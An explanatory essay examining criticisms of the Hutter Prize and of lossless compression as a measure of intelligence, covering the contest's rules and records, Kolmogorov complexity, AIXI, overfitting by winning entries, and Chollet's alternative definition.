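# Criticisms of compression as a measure of intelligence and of the Hutter Prize

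## What does the Hutter Prize measure, and why is compression linked to intelligence?

The Hutter Prize is an ongoing contest in lossless compression, or shortening a file so that a program can rebuild the exact original. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who works on the theory of artificial intelligence, launched it in 2006 and pays the winners himself. All contestants compress the same extract of the English Wikipedia. Anyone who shrinks it at least 1% further than the previous winner gets a cash award in proportion to the gain.

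On the Hutter Prize's page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, Hutter argues that compressing well is closely related to acting intelligently, so a compression contest should push programmers towards artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's). According to the page, "While intelligence is a slippery concept, file sizes are hard numbers." Critics accept that file sizes are objective but doubt that they measure intelligence.

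### The file, the rules and the record

The original contest used enwik8, the first 100 million bytes of a Wikipedia snapshot from March 2006, and had a fund of €50,000. In 2020 Hutter raised nearly everything tenfold, including the file, which became enwik9, the first billion bytes of the same snapshot, and the fund, which became €500,000. Hutter explains in the *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* FAQ that home computers had improved enough to handle the larger file, and that a billion bytes is arguably about as much non-visual information as a typical adult holds. Matt Mahoney, whose compressor set the contest's first baseline, had reached a similar figure in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (2006). He estimated that someone who spends several hours a day reading, writing, talking or listening gets through about a gigabyte of language in a lifetime.

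A contestant submits a compressor that turns enwik9 into a self-extracting archive, and the score is the combined size of the compressor and the archive. If program size didn't count, a contestant could easily cheat by putting a copy of enwik9 inside a one-gigabyte decompressor, which would then need an archive of zero bytes.

The Hutter Prize rules also cap memory at 10 GB and temporary disk space at 100 GB. They forbid GPUs, the graphics chips on which most large neural networks run. The time limit depends on the machine's speed and is about 50 hours on one core of the committee's test machines. Programs may not use outside files or the internet, and winners must publish their source code. If L is the old record and S the new one, the award is €500,000 × (L − S)/L. At the present record, that is about one euro for every 220 bytes saved, with a minimum award of €5,000.

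| Date | Winner | Total size (bytes) | Bits per character | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Alexander Rhatushnyak (baseline) | 116,673,681 | 0.933 | none |
| May 2021 | Artemiy Margaritov | 115,352,938 | 0.923 | €9,000 |
| July 2023 | Saurabh Kumar | 114,156,155 | 0.913 | €5,187 |
| February 2024 | Kaido Orav | 112,578,322 | 0.901 | €6,911 |
| September 2024 | Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll | 110,793,128 | 0.886 | €7,950 |

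Bits per character is the compressed size in bits divided by the number of characters, and lower is better. The current record is 110,793,128 bytes, which multiplied by 8 and divided by a billion gives about 0.89. This calculation treats each byte as one character, which is nearly right for English. As of April 2026 the prize page listed no later winner, but one declared entry is *cmix-obias*, a program descended from the record holder.

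Together with four earlier awards for enwik8, the listed payments add up to €37,895. The total at the top of the prize page, €29,945, leaves out the latest award, and the FAQ lists the 2021 award as €8,260 rather than €9,000. By either total, only a small part of the fund has been paid out. Hutter estimates that contestants would have to compress enwik9 to 43 MB, in steps of 1%, to collect a total of €500,000.

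Some programs have scored lower on the same file outside the prize. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks compressors on enwik9 with looser limits on computing and no prize money, and its leader in March 2026, nncp, scored 107,261,318 bytes. *tufazip* (He, 2026) reached 105,388,353 bytes with a neural network as the only predictor. *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* (Downing, 2026) reports that this run needs two Nvidia B200 GPUs and about a week, which would break the prize's rules in several ways. The two contests also count size differently. Mahoney's table lists the prize-winning program at 110,351,665 bytes because it leaves out the 441,463 bytes of the *fx2-cmix* compressor that the prize includes.

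### Why predicting text and compressing it are the same problem

A compressor saves space by giving short codes to likely text and long codes to unlikely text, so it needs to estimate how likely each piece of text is. For example, two hypothetical models could predict the phrase "roses are red" one word at a time. The uniform model gives each of the 65,536 words on its list the same probability. The English model uses rough statistics about which words follow which.

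| Word | Uniform model | Bits | English model | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| roses | 1/65,536 | 16 | 1/4,096 | 12 |
| are | 1/65,536 | 16 | 1/8 | 3 |
| red | 1/65,536 | 16 | 1/4 | 2 |
| Whole phrase | 1/2^48 | 48 | 1/2^17 | 17 |

Each word takes −log2 p bits, where p is the probability the model assigned to the word that came next, so doubling p shortens the code by one bit. The code length is the sum over the whole text. "Roses are red" has 13 characters including spaces, so the English model uses about 1.3 bits per character and the uniform model about 3.7. Words that the model assigned a low probability take more bits. If the English model gave "rod" a one-in-a-million chance after "roses are" and "rod" did come next, encoding it would take about 20 bits.

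Arithmetic coding turns these probabilities into a file. It assigns every possible text a slice of the line between 0 and 1, with a width equal to the text's probability, and writes down a binary fraction just long enough to fall within the right slice. Greene (2026) notes in *Compression and Intelligence* that for long texts the result is only a couple of bits longer than the ideal. The decompressor runs the same model. It computes the same probabilities for the first word, uses the fraction to identify that word, feeds it back into the model and goes on to the next.

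A compressor can also be used as a predictor. If it needs n bits for a text, it has in effect given that text a probability of 2^−n. Barry (2026), in *Can gzip be a language model?*, tested this with gzip, an ordinary file compressor that looks for repeated strings. Barry gave it some Shakespeare as context and searched for the continuations that added least to the compressed size. The output had speakers' names in capitals and recognisable words but made very little sense, roughly as one would expect from a predictor that can only match strings.

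So far the model itself has been free. The prize charges for it, and the usual way to write down the full bill is the two-part code:

L(M) + log2(1/P(X|M))

Here X is the data, M is the model, L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and P(X|M) is the probability the model assigns to the data. A model that contains all of enwik9 makes the second term zero, but L(M) is then as large as the file. A model that treats every string of bits as equally likely takes almost no space to describe but does not compress the data. Good models lie in between. An improvement of 0.01 bits per character on enwik9 saves 1.25 MB, so it reduces the total only if it adds less than 1.25 MB to the program.

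A neural network's learned weights (the numbers that training adjusts) take up a lot of space, but online compression avoids having to store them. The compressor starts with an untrained network, predicts the next piece of text, encodes that piece, and only then trains on it. The decompressor starts from the same untrained network, decodes the same piece and makes the same adjustment. The two networks stay identical to the end of the file, so the program needs to contain only the short instructions for learning the weights. Early predictions are poor, and poor predictions take more bits to encode, so an online score reflects how fast a model learns as well as how good it ends up.

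He's program combines the two approaches. Even at one byte each, its network's 163 million weights would take more space than the entire compressed result. So He stored a much smaller pre-trained starting point of 4.33 MB, and the network does the rest of its learning during compression and again during decompression.

### The theory behind the contest

Hutter's case for the prize rests on three idealised notions, none of which any real computer can carry out exactly.

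The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it on a chosen universal computer. A thousand digits of π look random, but a short program prints them, so their complexity is low. Switching programming languages changes this length by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two languages.

Solomonoff induction applies the same idea to prediction. It mixes the predictions of every program consistent with the data so far. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight in the mixture. If the data were those digits of π, the short program that computes π would soon dominate the mixture and supply the next digit.

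Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, combines this kind of prediction with planning. At every step it receives an observation and a numerical reward, predicts the results of each course of action, and takes the one with the highest expected reward. Mahoney describes AIXI more loosely, as an agent that guesses that its surroundings run on the shortest program consistent with everything it has seen.

### From compression to intelligence

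Mahoney's own argument needs no agent. It holds that ideal text compression would amount to passing the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Let P(s) be the probability that a person would produce the text s. An ideal compressor of human text has to be able to compute P(s) for any s, including any question followed by any answer. For a question q and an answer a, it can then work out

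P(a|q) = P(qa)/P(q),

which is the chance that a person asked q would reply a. If the machine picks its replies with those probabilities, they follow exactly the same distribution as a person's, and the judge has nothing to go on. The argument assumes that the judge and the human contestant share one P. Mahoney thinks that dropping this assumption only makes things easier for the machine, since a judge who expects people to differ will put some oddities down to normal variation.

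An obvious objection is that people understand language well but are very bad at compressing it. Mahoney answers that they lack only the ability to reproduce the same probabilities exactly when decompressing, which is easy for a computer and impossible for a brain. The difficult part is recognizing that "roses are red" is likelier than "roses are rod", and people do that instantly and without effort.

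This argument seems right for a perfect compressor, but it supports much weaker conclusions about compressors that are merely good. A real model misses the ideal by some number of bits, and the total doesn't show whether the loss is in punctuation or in the sort of exchange a judge would try. Mahoney put human-level prediction at about 1 bit per character, near the middle of the range of 0.6 to 1.3 that Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 by asking people to guess the next letter. No compressor had reached that level in 2006. The current record holder, fx2-cmix, uses fewer bits per character than that, but no one would call it a good conversationalist. The comparison is rough, because Shannon's figures are for plain letters and spaces, while about a quarter of enwik9 consists of tables, links and markup. Mahoney wrote that it was not known whether the benchmark would lead to AI.

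Disputes about the prize often conflate three claims that need different kinds of support. One of them, that compression is equivalent to prediction, is a theorem and therefore settled.

There is a strong argument that better prediction helps an agent act well, since choosing between actions means foreseeing their results. But AIXI also has a goal and a way of planning for it, and a file compressor has neither. In a newsgroup thread that Bowery (2006) titled *Compression is Equivalent to General Intelligence*, David Kinny objected that Hutter's 2000 paper never mentions compression. Kinny accepted that an agent with exact probabilities could both maximise its reward and compress its observations optimally, but saw no lesson for machines with realistic resources in a method that searches through all possible programs. Mahoney's reply was sensible and much more modest than the thread's title.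 He said that the prize was there to support "the lesser goal of language modeling" and that AIXI, as a proven result, needed no experimental support.

Critics dispute the claim that the size of one compressed file measures intelligence. Hutter's best evidence for it is an example in the FAQ, a Wikipedia passage on markup languages with twelve words blanked out. Simple pattern matching suggests a few of the missing words. Others require grammar or knowledge of the subject, and one, "two", requires counting the items in the list that follows. Each blank a program can fill saves bits, so understanding does make files smaller.

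A smaller file doesn't necessarily reflect more understanding. The changes that won the 2024 award included new language processing and a new order for the Wikipedia articles, and the score combines the savings from both into one number. Even the prize page says only that a better compressor "likely" has to be smarter, and He, who worked on the problem because of its link to intelligence, calls compression on one file a limited measure of intelligence.

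## Does compressing one Wikipedia file without loss reward noise and trivia?

To win the Hutter Prize, a program must reproduce every character of enwik9, including spelling mistakes, editors' user numbers and arbitrary word choices. People who understand an article usually remember the main points and forget the rest. Critics therefore object that the contest rewards encoding details that an intelligent reader would throw away. In the comments on Slashdot's *Sixth 'Hutter Prize' Awarded for Achieving New Data Compression Milestone* (2023), one reader called the lossless rule "essentially identical to forbidding comprehension", because it treats all bits as equally important.

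### Noise

Hutter replies in the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest Frequently Asked Questions & Answers* that enwik9 is very clean, with few spelling or grammatical errors. He adds that it isn't always clear what is an error and what is useful data. Someone who types "z" for "y" may be used to another country's keyboard, so that typo may be more common in articles on some subjects. A program that found this connection would save space by learning a real pattern in who writes about which subjects.

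He is probably right about the prose, but the file also records the time of each page's last edit, to the second. Mahoney's *About the Test Data* reports 243,426 page titles. Even if a program were given the hour of each edit, it would still have to encode one of 3,600 roughly equally likely combinations of minute and second, which takes log2 3,600, or about 11.8 bits. Over the whole file that comes to about 360 KB, a third of what a contestant must save to win an award. Wikipedia numbers its revisions roughly in order of time, so a program could partly predict the time from the revision number, but it would then have to encode the revision number.

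Hutter's other main reply is that all contestants face the same noise, so it gives nobody an advantage. Suppose that noise takes up 50 MB of every program's compressed file, and that a new program shrinks the rest, which encodes the structure, from 60 MB to 57 MB.

| | Old program | New program | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 50 MB | 50 MB | 0% |
| Structure | 60 MB | 57 MB | 5% |
| Total | 110 MB | 107 MB | 2.7% |

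The better program still ranks higher, so Hutter is right about the ranking. But its author would receive about €13,600 instead of the €25,000 that a 5% gain would earn, and anyone reading the scores would underestimate the advance. The dilution also gets worse as programs improve. If structure took up only 30 MB, it would have to shrink by 2.7% to cut the total by 1%.

The reply works only for noise that no program can predict. Edit times, table layouts and user numbers are partly predictable, and programs differ in how well they predict them. A program that saves 1 MB by modelling prose better will lose to one that saves 1.5 MB on edit records and tables.

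### Could the contest allow losses?

Hutter also points out that any lossy compressor can be made lossless if the program rebuilds a corrected version of the file and then restores the original errors from a stored table. Readers debated the same idea in the comments on Slashdot's *New Hutter Prize Awarded for Even Smaller Data Compression Milestone* (2024). One suggested appending a list of errata. Another replied that the contest would then also reward compressing the errata, and that these are mostly different ways of wording the same thing.

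Encoding a sentence's exact wording may take enough bits to matter. Mahoney estimated that if there are 1,000 ways to express an idea in a sentence, specifying one takes log2 1,000, or about 10 bits, which he thought too small to matter. But at the current record's average rate, a 100-character sentence takes about 89 bits, so its wording would account for about a ninth of the total. By comparison, no award for enwik9 has been for a gain of even 2%. The 10-bit estimate also holds only if the program can work out all 1,000 wordings and give each a probability. A plain table of corrections to a paraphrase could easily be longer than the original sentence.

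Still, a lossy contest would be much harder to run. Mahoney notes that it would need human judges to assess the restored text, as people judge the quality of JPEG images or MP3 recordings. Without some penalty for losses, a program that deleted the file would win. One Slashdot reader proposed a score that combines size with accuracy, but then someone would have to decide how many bytes to add for a wrong date. Lossless scoring avoids such decisions, which is a good reason for a contest with prize money to accept some dilution.

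### Trivia

Another objection, which would apply even if enwik9 contained no errors, is that bits measure surprise rather than importance. If an article gives someone's year of birth and 100 years are equally likely, encoding the year takes log2 100, or about 6.6 bits. Suppose another article says "Clara lent Ruth her car, and she returned it on Friday," and the next sentence names the person who returned the car. A program that can't determine whether "she" was Clara or Ruth needs one bit to choose between them, while a program that infers that it was Ruth needs almost none.

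So understanding who did what saves one bit here. Better statistics about birth dates, which narrow the range from 100 years to 50, also save one bit. The two improvements count equally toward the score, although the ability to follow a story is useful for far more than compressing biographies.

This worry applies to enwik9. By Mahoney's count, the word "Census" occurs 301,709 times, more often than the lower-case word "he", mainly because of a long run of articles on American towns. Someone apparently generated these articles from a table of census data, and a compressor can save a lot of space by learning their template.

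One defence of the prize is that a program needs to understand language on every page, so the small savings from understanding it could add up to more than any number of tricks with dates would save. But Fraser (2026) argues in *The Hutter Prize* that deep semantic understanding, such as a grasp of how a discourse is structured, makes a model larger without saving enough bits to offset the increase. This is a judgement, not a measurement, but it is plausible for the small, fast programs that the rules require.

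### Separating structure from randomness

A measure that counted only the learnable part of a file would directly address the noise objection. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes one based on the two-part code. Among models that can run within a fixed computing budget, it uses the one that gives the shortest total length for the model and the data encoded with it. The length of that model is the data's epiplexity, or structural information. The length of the encoded data is the data's time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to anyone with that budget.

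A configuration file full of random passwords and access keys has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because it contains nothing to learn. A file that repeats one line of code has little entropy or epiplexity. Photographs of animals have plenty of both, but shuffling their pixels destroys the structure and leaves the randomness.

Epiplexity's time limit affects what counts as noise. Mahoney gives the example of a billion zero bytes encrypted with the key "foobar". Their Kolmogorov complexity is tiny because a short program can produce them, but they look like noise to anyone without the key, so epiplexity classes them as nearly all noise. An older notion, sophistication, also separates structure from randomness, but it sets no time limit and nobody can compute it.

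In the record-holding Hutter Prize entry, the program and its stored data take up less than 1% of the total size. The rest isn't all noise, as a naive reading of the two-part code would imply, because the program learns as it goes and the archive includes the extra bits it uses while learning. Finzi and colleagues suggest a rough way to estimate those bits by adding up how far the number used for each prediction exceeds the final rate. Suppose a program averages 1.2 bits per character over a billion characters and has reached 0.9 by the end. The extra 0.3 bits per character amount to 37.5 MB of learned structure, and the other 112.5 MB is what the program still couldn't predict. This assumes that the text is equally difficult throughout, which isn't true of enwik9 because it contains a block of town articles.

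Epiplexity describes a dataset, and Finzi and colleagues propose it for choosing training data, so it would not replace the prize's ranking of compressors. It could show how much of enwik9 is worth learning with a given amount of computing, but it doesn't answer the trivia objection, because the template of a census article is structure, just as grammar is. They say that their measure doesn't account for whether a structure is useful for a particular task, and that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success on unfamiliar tasks.

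### A single English file from 2006

Even a perfect measure of structure would measure only the structure in this file, which is in one language, contains no pictures or sound, and has been public for twenty years.

Hutter accepts that people learn by sight and touch before they learn language. He argues that a program could still learn about the world from how words are related in a large body of text, and he cites the deaf and blind writer Helen Keller. Keller is a weak example, because she learned her first words by touch. Hutter has a better practical argument, which is that video would run to terabytes and most of the work would go into modelling physics. Mahoney's figures for speech support this. In 2006, good-quality speech took about 8,000 bits per second, while a compressed transcript would need about 20, so in an audio contest the words would hardly affect the score.

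The choice of English is less well justified. Mahoney wrote that a multilingual file would encourage general methods over hand-written English rules, and would reward translation, because many articles repeat the same information in different languages. He chose English because it was the most widely used language on the internet and in Wikipedia, and admitted he was biased.

A quarter of the file is markup. Hutter defends including it by arguing that people made it too, and that the remaining text is hard enough to require AI regardless. Mahoney tested the effect of markup in 2006 by reducing enwik9 to plain lower-case words, with numbers spelled out. Most of the best compressors achieved a ratio within about 3% of their ratio on the full file. This is good evidence that markup didn't distort the scores much at the time, but those programs predate the winners that have special predictors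 for links and tables.

The lack of a hidden test set is a bigger problem. Machine learning researchers normally test a model on data it wasn't trained on. Hutter objects that the training and test sets may overlap, that a secret file may leak, and that a huge network could already have been trained on any public text. He prefers to count the program's size toward the score. Online compression also works somewhat like a test, since the program must predict each passage before training on it.

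But the programmers have already seen every passage. They can compress the file again and again, keeping whatever changes to their program make the result smaller. Counting the program's size toward the score does little to discourage this, because recording which of 1,000 settings worked best adds only about 10 bits. Mahoney's *Rules for the Large Text Compression Benchmark* explicitly allows programs that fail on every file except enwik9. He conceded in 2006 that only secret data can prevent tuning, but he wanted anyone to be able to check the results.

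*The 2026 Algorithmic Information Theory Data Compression Challenge* (Ribeiro, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that combined a size limit with hidden files. The organisers gave contestants eight public files and kept eight more hidden until the final evaluation. The files included Wikipedia text, source code, protein sequences and astronomical images, and decompressors could be no larger than 1 MB. The organisers evaluated 117 valid programs. Hidden files would be awkward for a prize that runs for decades, since each needs replacing once it is published, but Hutter could test each new winner on a fresh piece of Wikipedia without changing how he awards the money.

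### What the winners changed

The figures published with *fx2-cmix*, the current record holder, show that the measured size does include code and data built into the programs. The program code and a dictionary of 44,515 words count twice because both the compressor and the decompressor need them. Only the compressor needs the list that reorders the articles, presumably because the decompressor can sort them back by page number.

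| Part of the entry | Size (bytes) | Times counted | Contribution (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed text | 110,111,245 | 1 | 110,111,245 |
| Article order | 201,043 | 1 | 201,043 |
| Dictionary | 100,088 | 2 | 200,176 |
| Program code | 140,332 | 2 | 280,664 |
| Total | | | 110,793,128 |

The list giving the article order is useless for any other file. Artemiy Margaritov's starlit, the 2021 winner, introduced the method of placing related articles near each other, which helps because compressors predict best from similar text they have processed recently. As Margaritov explained in the discussion under Bowery's *Hutter Prize Entry "STARLIT" Open For Comments* (2021), the method describes each article by 300 numbers and then looks for the shortest route through all the articles, as in the travelling salesman problem. For fx2-cmix, Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll used 1,024 numbers per article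 from an outside neural network, and then moved some types of page to the end by hand. The entry includes some information from that network, in the form of a 201 KB list, without including the network itself.

Margaritov also tuned the random seed that sets the starting weights of starlit's neural network. This saved about 30 KB on the AMD processor used for tuning, but nothing on the Intel machines that Knoll and Mahoney used. The saving was trivial, but the tuning is a clear case of overfitting, which means fitting accidents of one test that don't carry over to another.

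Other gains were more general. Knoll (2021), in *cmix-hp*, compared a modified starlit with the original on the same computer and found that its result was about 1% smaller. The main change was a much larger model that predicts the next character from what followed the same characters earlier, which should help with any long text. Saurabh Kumar's fast-cmix, which won in 2023, came within 26 KB of cmix-hp's final size, and its contribution was to run much faster. Bowery (2023), in *Saurabh Kumar's fast-cmix wins €5187 Hutter Prize Award!*, defended this against the complaint that it was "mere" optimisation, arguing that efficient methods for ordinary processors could influence future hardware. They may, but making a program faster doesn't improve its understanding.

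The two awards in 2024 went to programs that combined both kinds of change. Orav's fx-cmix added predictors for Wikipedia's links, tables, templates and lists, and a general component that looks for earlier matching text. Its successor, fx2-cmix, reduces words to their stems and labels some by type, such as article or conjunction. It also keeps several histories of recent words, some without articles and conjunctions, so that the words that carry meaning are closer together. Orav and Knoll credit the new word types with large improvements. These word rules would help with other English text but not with Finnish.

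The total fell by 5.9 MB from the 2019 baseline to the current record. The 2023 award accounts for 1.2 MB, or a fifth, nearly all of it from general modelling and speed. The rest came from entries that combined general improvements with tuning to Wikipedia or to enwik9 itself, and the published descriptions don't fully separate the two contributions. Fraser suspects that recent entries overfit enwik9, unlike PAQ8, the older family of compressors from which they descend. Testing these entries on a later Wikipedia snapshot, with its articles ordered by the same method, would resolve much of this uncertainty.

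Hutter concedes in the FAQ that the top programs may be "somewhat tuned to enwik9", but predicts that major progress will come from programs that learn the rules of language from the data rather than from rules people write. The fx2-cmix result fits that prediction poorly, because Orav and Knoll decided which words to leave out of the program's histories. The bytes this saved are evidence of their understanding of English at least as much as the program's.

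## Would the best possible compressor be intelligent?

The winning programs are far from the ideal in Hutter's theory, which is the shortest program that prints enwik9. That program's length is the file's Kolmogorov complexity. If neither that program nor an agent built on the same principle would be intelligent, then compressing the file further wouldn't necessarily lead to intelligence.

### The shortest program

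Nobody can write a program that computes Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose someone had a 1 MB program that returned the complexity of any string. A few extra lines would make it go through all strings in order of length and print the first with a complexity above 10 MB. Such strings exist, because there are more strings than programs of 10 MB or less. But the extended program prints that string and is barely longer than 1 MB, so the string's complexity can't be above 10 MB. The same argument rules out a longer program if the threshold is raised to match.

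Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, shows that no computable function can even estimate the true complexity of every string to within a fixed margin. If an estimate were always within 1 MB, subtracting 1 MB from it would give a number that never exceeded the true value. Searching for the first string where that number passed 10 MB would then lead to the same contradiction.

Real scores are therefore only upper bounds. A 110.8 MB entry proves that the complexity of enwik9 is no higher than that, but doesn't show how much lower it is. Hutter's Human Knowledge Compression Contest FAQ describes a search that would reach the limit with unlimited computing. It would run all programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and keep the shortest one that had printed the file so far. The search would eventually find the shortest program, but nobody would know that it had, because some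 shorter programs would always still be running and there is no general way to tell whether a running program will ever finish.

Not knowing the smallest possible size doesn't affect the ranking, since anyone can see which of two archives is smaller. But it makes progress hard to interpret. The latest award was for a saving of 1.8 MB. If the limit is 75 MB, the size Hutter thinks people might achieve according to Shannon's lowest estimate, that saving closed about 5% of the remaining gap. If the limit is a few kilobytes, it closed 1.6%.

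Hutter considers it possible that enwik9 could be compressed to a few kilobytes. If the universe follows computable laws from a simple starting state, a short program could simulate it up to the moment in 2006 when someone saved the Wikipedia snapshot. Hutter allows about 100 bits for locating enwik9 in the simulation and roughly 10,000 bits for interpreting and printing it. The first figure looks too low, since picking out one cubic metre of the observable universe takes about 270 bits, but a few hundred more would barely change the total. Quantum events are a bigger problem because, if they are truly random, the program would also have to store the outcomes that affected the file.

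Nobody could run such a program, so it would be useless as a compressor. It would be odd to say that it contained no knowledge, because the simulation would include everyone who wrote Wikipedia. But an intelligent system has to produce its answers while they are still useful, and Kolmogorov complexity does not take running time into account.

One theoretical remedy, Levin complexity, adds a bit to a program's length each time its running time doubles. Hutter points out that this penalty is tiny, since a program that takes 30 days gets only 21 more bits than one that takes a second. At that rate, a program 10^120 times slower than its rival would get 399 more bits, or 50 bytes, so the simulated universe would still win easily.

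The prize's time limit of about 50 hours does exclude it. The limit also makes the best possible score computable in principle, because the judges could run each program smaller than the record and stop it after 50 hours. There are about 2^886,000,000 such programs, so this isn't practical, but it means that uncomputability is a problem for the theory rather than for the contest. However, Hutter's theory is about predictors with unlimited time, and its results don't automatically hold for the best program that finishes in 50 hours.

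### What AIXI adds to compression

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, has the same problem. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter calls it "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm", because it is only limit-computable. A program could keep improving its estimate of AIXI's next action and eventually settle on the right one, but it could never determine that it had done so.

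The definition also contains a part that has nothing to do with compression. To value a plan, AIXI adds up

2^−ℓ(q) × (r_k + … + r_m)

over every program q that is consistent with its experience so far. Here ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, and the r's are the rewards that q predicts from the present step k to the final step m. The weight 2^−ℓ(q) comes from Solomonoff induction. The rewards and the choice of m don't.

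Suppose an agent can take €1 now or wait nine steps for €10. An agent that plans one step ahead takes the €1, and one that plans ten steps ahead waits. Both could have the same model of the world and compress their observations to the same size, so a compression score can't distinguish them.

AIXI's behaviour also depends on the universal computer that defines program length. This choice matters little for prediction. If a badly chosen computer makes the right program 1,000 bits longer, the compressed size grows by about 1,000 bits in total, however long the data are. For enwik9, that would be 125 bytes. But an agent's actions determine which data it gets, so a bad starting assumption can prevent the agent from ever seeing the evidence against it.

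In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI can behave badly if it starts with a bad prior, the set of weights an agent gives to possible worlds before it has any evidence. One of their examples, the dogmatic prior, can lock AIXI into almost any fixed way of behaving. For instance, AIXI might have to choose between two levers, with a prior based on a universal computer on which nearly all the short programs describe worlds where pulling lever B ends all rewards forever. As long as lever A gives reasonably good rewards, AIXI keeps pulling it and never finds out that lever B gives ten times as much.

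The indifference prior uses a universal computer on which each program begins with a string of m bits, which flips some of the agent's first m actions before they take effect. All such strings are equally long and so have equal weight, which makes every sequence of actions equally likely to turn into any other. An agent that cares only about those m steps then has no reason to prefer any action. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a prior that stops a time-limited version of AIXI from acting at all.

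These priors are contrived, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* concludes that they undermine all the existing proofs that AIXI is optimal. They also make the Legg–Hutter intelligence score, which rates an agent by its rewards across all computable environments, depend on the choice of universal computer. Better exploration helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its current weight and acts as if it were true. Such an agent would sometimes pull lever B, but exploration is another thing a file compressor doesn't have to do.

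The prize avoids most of this problem by having all contestants write for an ordinary PC, although that choice isn't neutral. Building an English dictionary into the PC would save the current record holder about 200 KB, less than a fifth of the reduction a new award requires, but building in a large language model would make the existing records meaningless.

Hutter's defenders can fairly reply that an ideal can be useful even if it can't be built. The best text compressors already combine the predictions of many models and give more weight to those that have been right, which is a crude, computable version of Solomonoff's mixture. This reply is a good defence of the theory as a source of methods but a weaker defence of the score, because the simulated universe example shows that the shortest program and the most useful one can be very different, and nobody knows how far compressors can improve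 before the two goals diverge.

### Does a short description discard what the future needs?

AI researcher François Chollet objects to equating even ideal compression with intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that intelligence is the ability to cope with new situations, and that preparing for them works against compression. Asked about the Hutter Prize on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2020, he called it a fun test based on a beautiful idea that he had once believed. But he now thought that compression "is a tool for cognition. It is not cognition itself."

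Chollet's main example was the shortest program that would have made a child behave optimally, in terms of rewards and punishments, for the first ten years of life. That program would be hopeless for the next seventy, because it would lack everything that hadn't yet been useful. Children play and explore, and pick up a lot of apparently pointless knowledge, some of which turns out to matter. Similarly, the shortest winning strategy for the past twenty years of the stock market might be to buy Apple and later Tesla, but a sensible investor holds a mixed portfolio.

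The 2019 paper has a smaller example. A program is given two labelled points on a line, −0.75 (False) and 0.15 (True), and must label a third, −0.1. One of the shortest rules that fit the first two points is "x > 0", which labels the third False. A longer program stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one. Since −0.1 is 0.25 from 0.15 and 0.65 from −0.75, this program labels it True.

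| Point | "x > 0" | Nearest point | Chollet's label | Label flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | False | False | False | False |
| 0.15 | True | True | True | True |
| −0.1 | False | True | True | False |

The short rule fails and the longer program succeeds with Chollet's label, but flipping the label reverses the result. The two programs disagree only between −0.3 (the midpoint of the stored points) and 0, and the first two labels contain no information about that interval. So the example proves that the shortest rule can fail, but not that longer ones generally do better.

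Chollet's answer is that if the simplest rule for the past still works, the task required no generalization by Chollet's definition. But "x > 0" would have correctly labelled a new point, which most people would call generalizing. Excluding such cases makes the claim that compression works against generalization true by definition, and much less interesting.

The objection also doesn't apply to Solomonoff induction, which doesn't rely on the shortest program alone. Suppose "x > 0" takes 10 bits to write, "x > −0.3" takes 15, and these are the only rules. The shorter rule then has 2^5, or 32, times the weight, so the mixture of the two gives True a probability of 1/33 at x = −0.1. If the label turns out to be True, encoding it takes about 5 bits. That label rules out the shorter rule, so all the weight moves to the longer one after a single bad forecast.

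That reply is complete only if the predictor can survive its mistakes and has room for the full mixture of hypotheses. A single wrong forecast can kill an agent, and a real compressor can hold only a tiny fraction of the possible hypotheses, so it may already have discarded the one it needs.

Another reply is that the Hutter Prize requires lossless compression. Contestants must compress the experience itself, whereas Chollet's child compresses only a policy, the rule for what to do, and discards the experience behind it. The stock-market example has the same flaw, because "buy Apple" is a short description of the best strategy in hindsight, not of twenty years of prices. A good compressor of prices would spread its probabilities over many outcomes for next year, and anyone planning with those probabilities would want a mixed portfolio too. The Human Knowledge Compression Contest FAQ makes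 a similar point, that storing what looks like noise "allows future reconsideration".

Chollet's complaint that compression throws too much away is in tension with the complaint about noise, which is that lossless scoring makes programs keep too much. If details that seem useless may matter later, keeping them is a point in the prize's favour. Someone could consistently hold both views by objecting that the score gives trivia too much weight and that a short model leaves out too many possibilities, but neither objection follows from the other.

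Chollet's argument survives only as a doubt about how well the prize tests adaptation. Hutter claims in the FAQ that sequential compression covers all the other kinds of learning, including learning from a few examples and coping with data unlike the training data, because the ultimate compressor finds every regularity. That may be true of the ultimate compressor, but a real one benefits from adapting only where enwik9 changes, such as at the start of the long run of census articles. Adapting to that change in one article instead of twenty would probably save a few kilobytes out of 110 MB.

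### Chollet's alternative measure

Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. Under this definition, high skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, but programmers can build a chess machine that can't learn anything else. Chollet argues that people who infer intelligence from a program's skill are confusing the program's intelligence with that of the people who made it.

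Roughly, each task in a chosen range contributes

skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

to the measure, weighted by how much we value the task. Generalization difficulty is itself a ratio:

GD = H(Sol | TrainSol) / H(Sol)

H is Kolmogorov complexity. Sol is the shortest program that reaches the required skill on the test, and TrainSol is the shortest one that performs perfectly in training. The numerator is the number of bits needed to turn the training solution into the test solution. A ratio of 0 means the training solution already works, and a ratio near 1 means it hardly helps.

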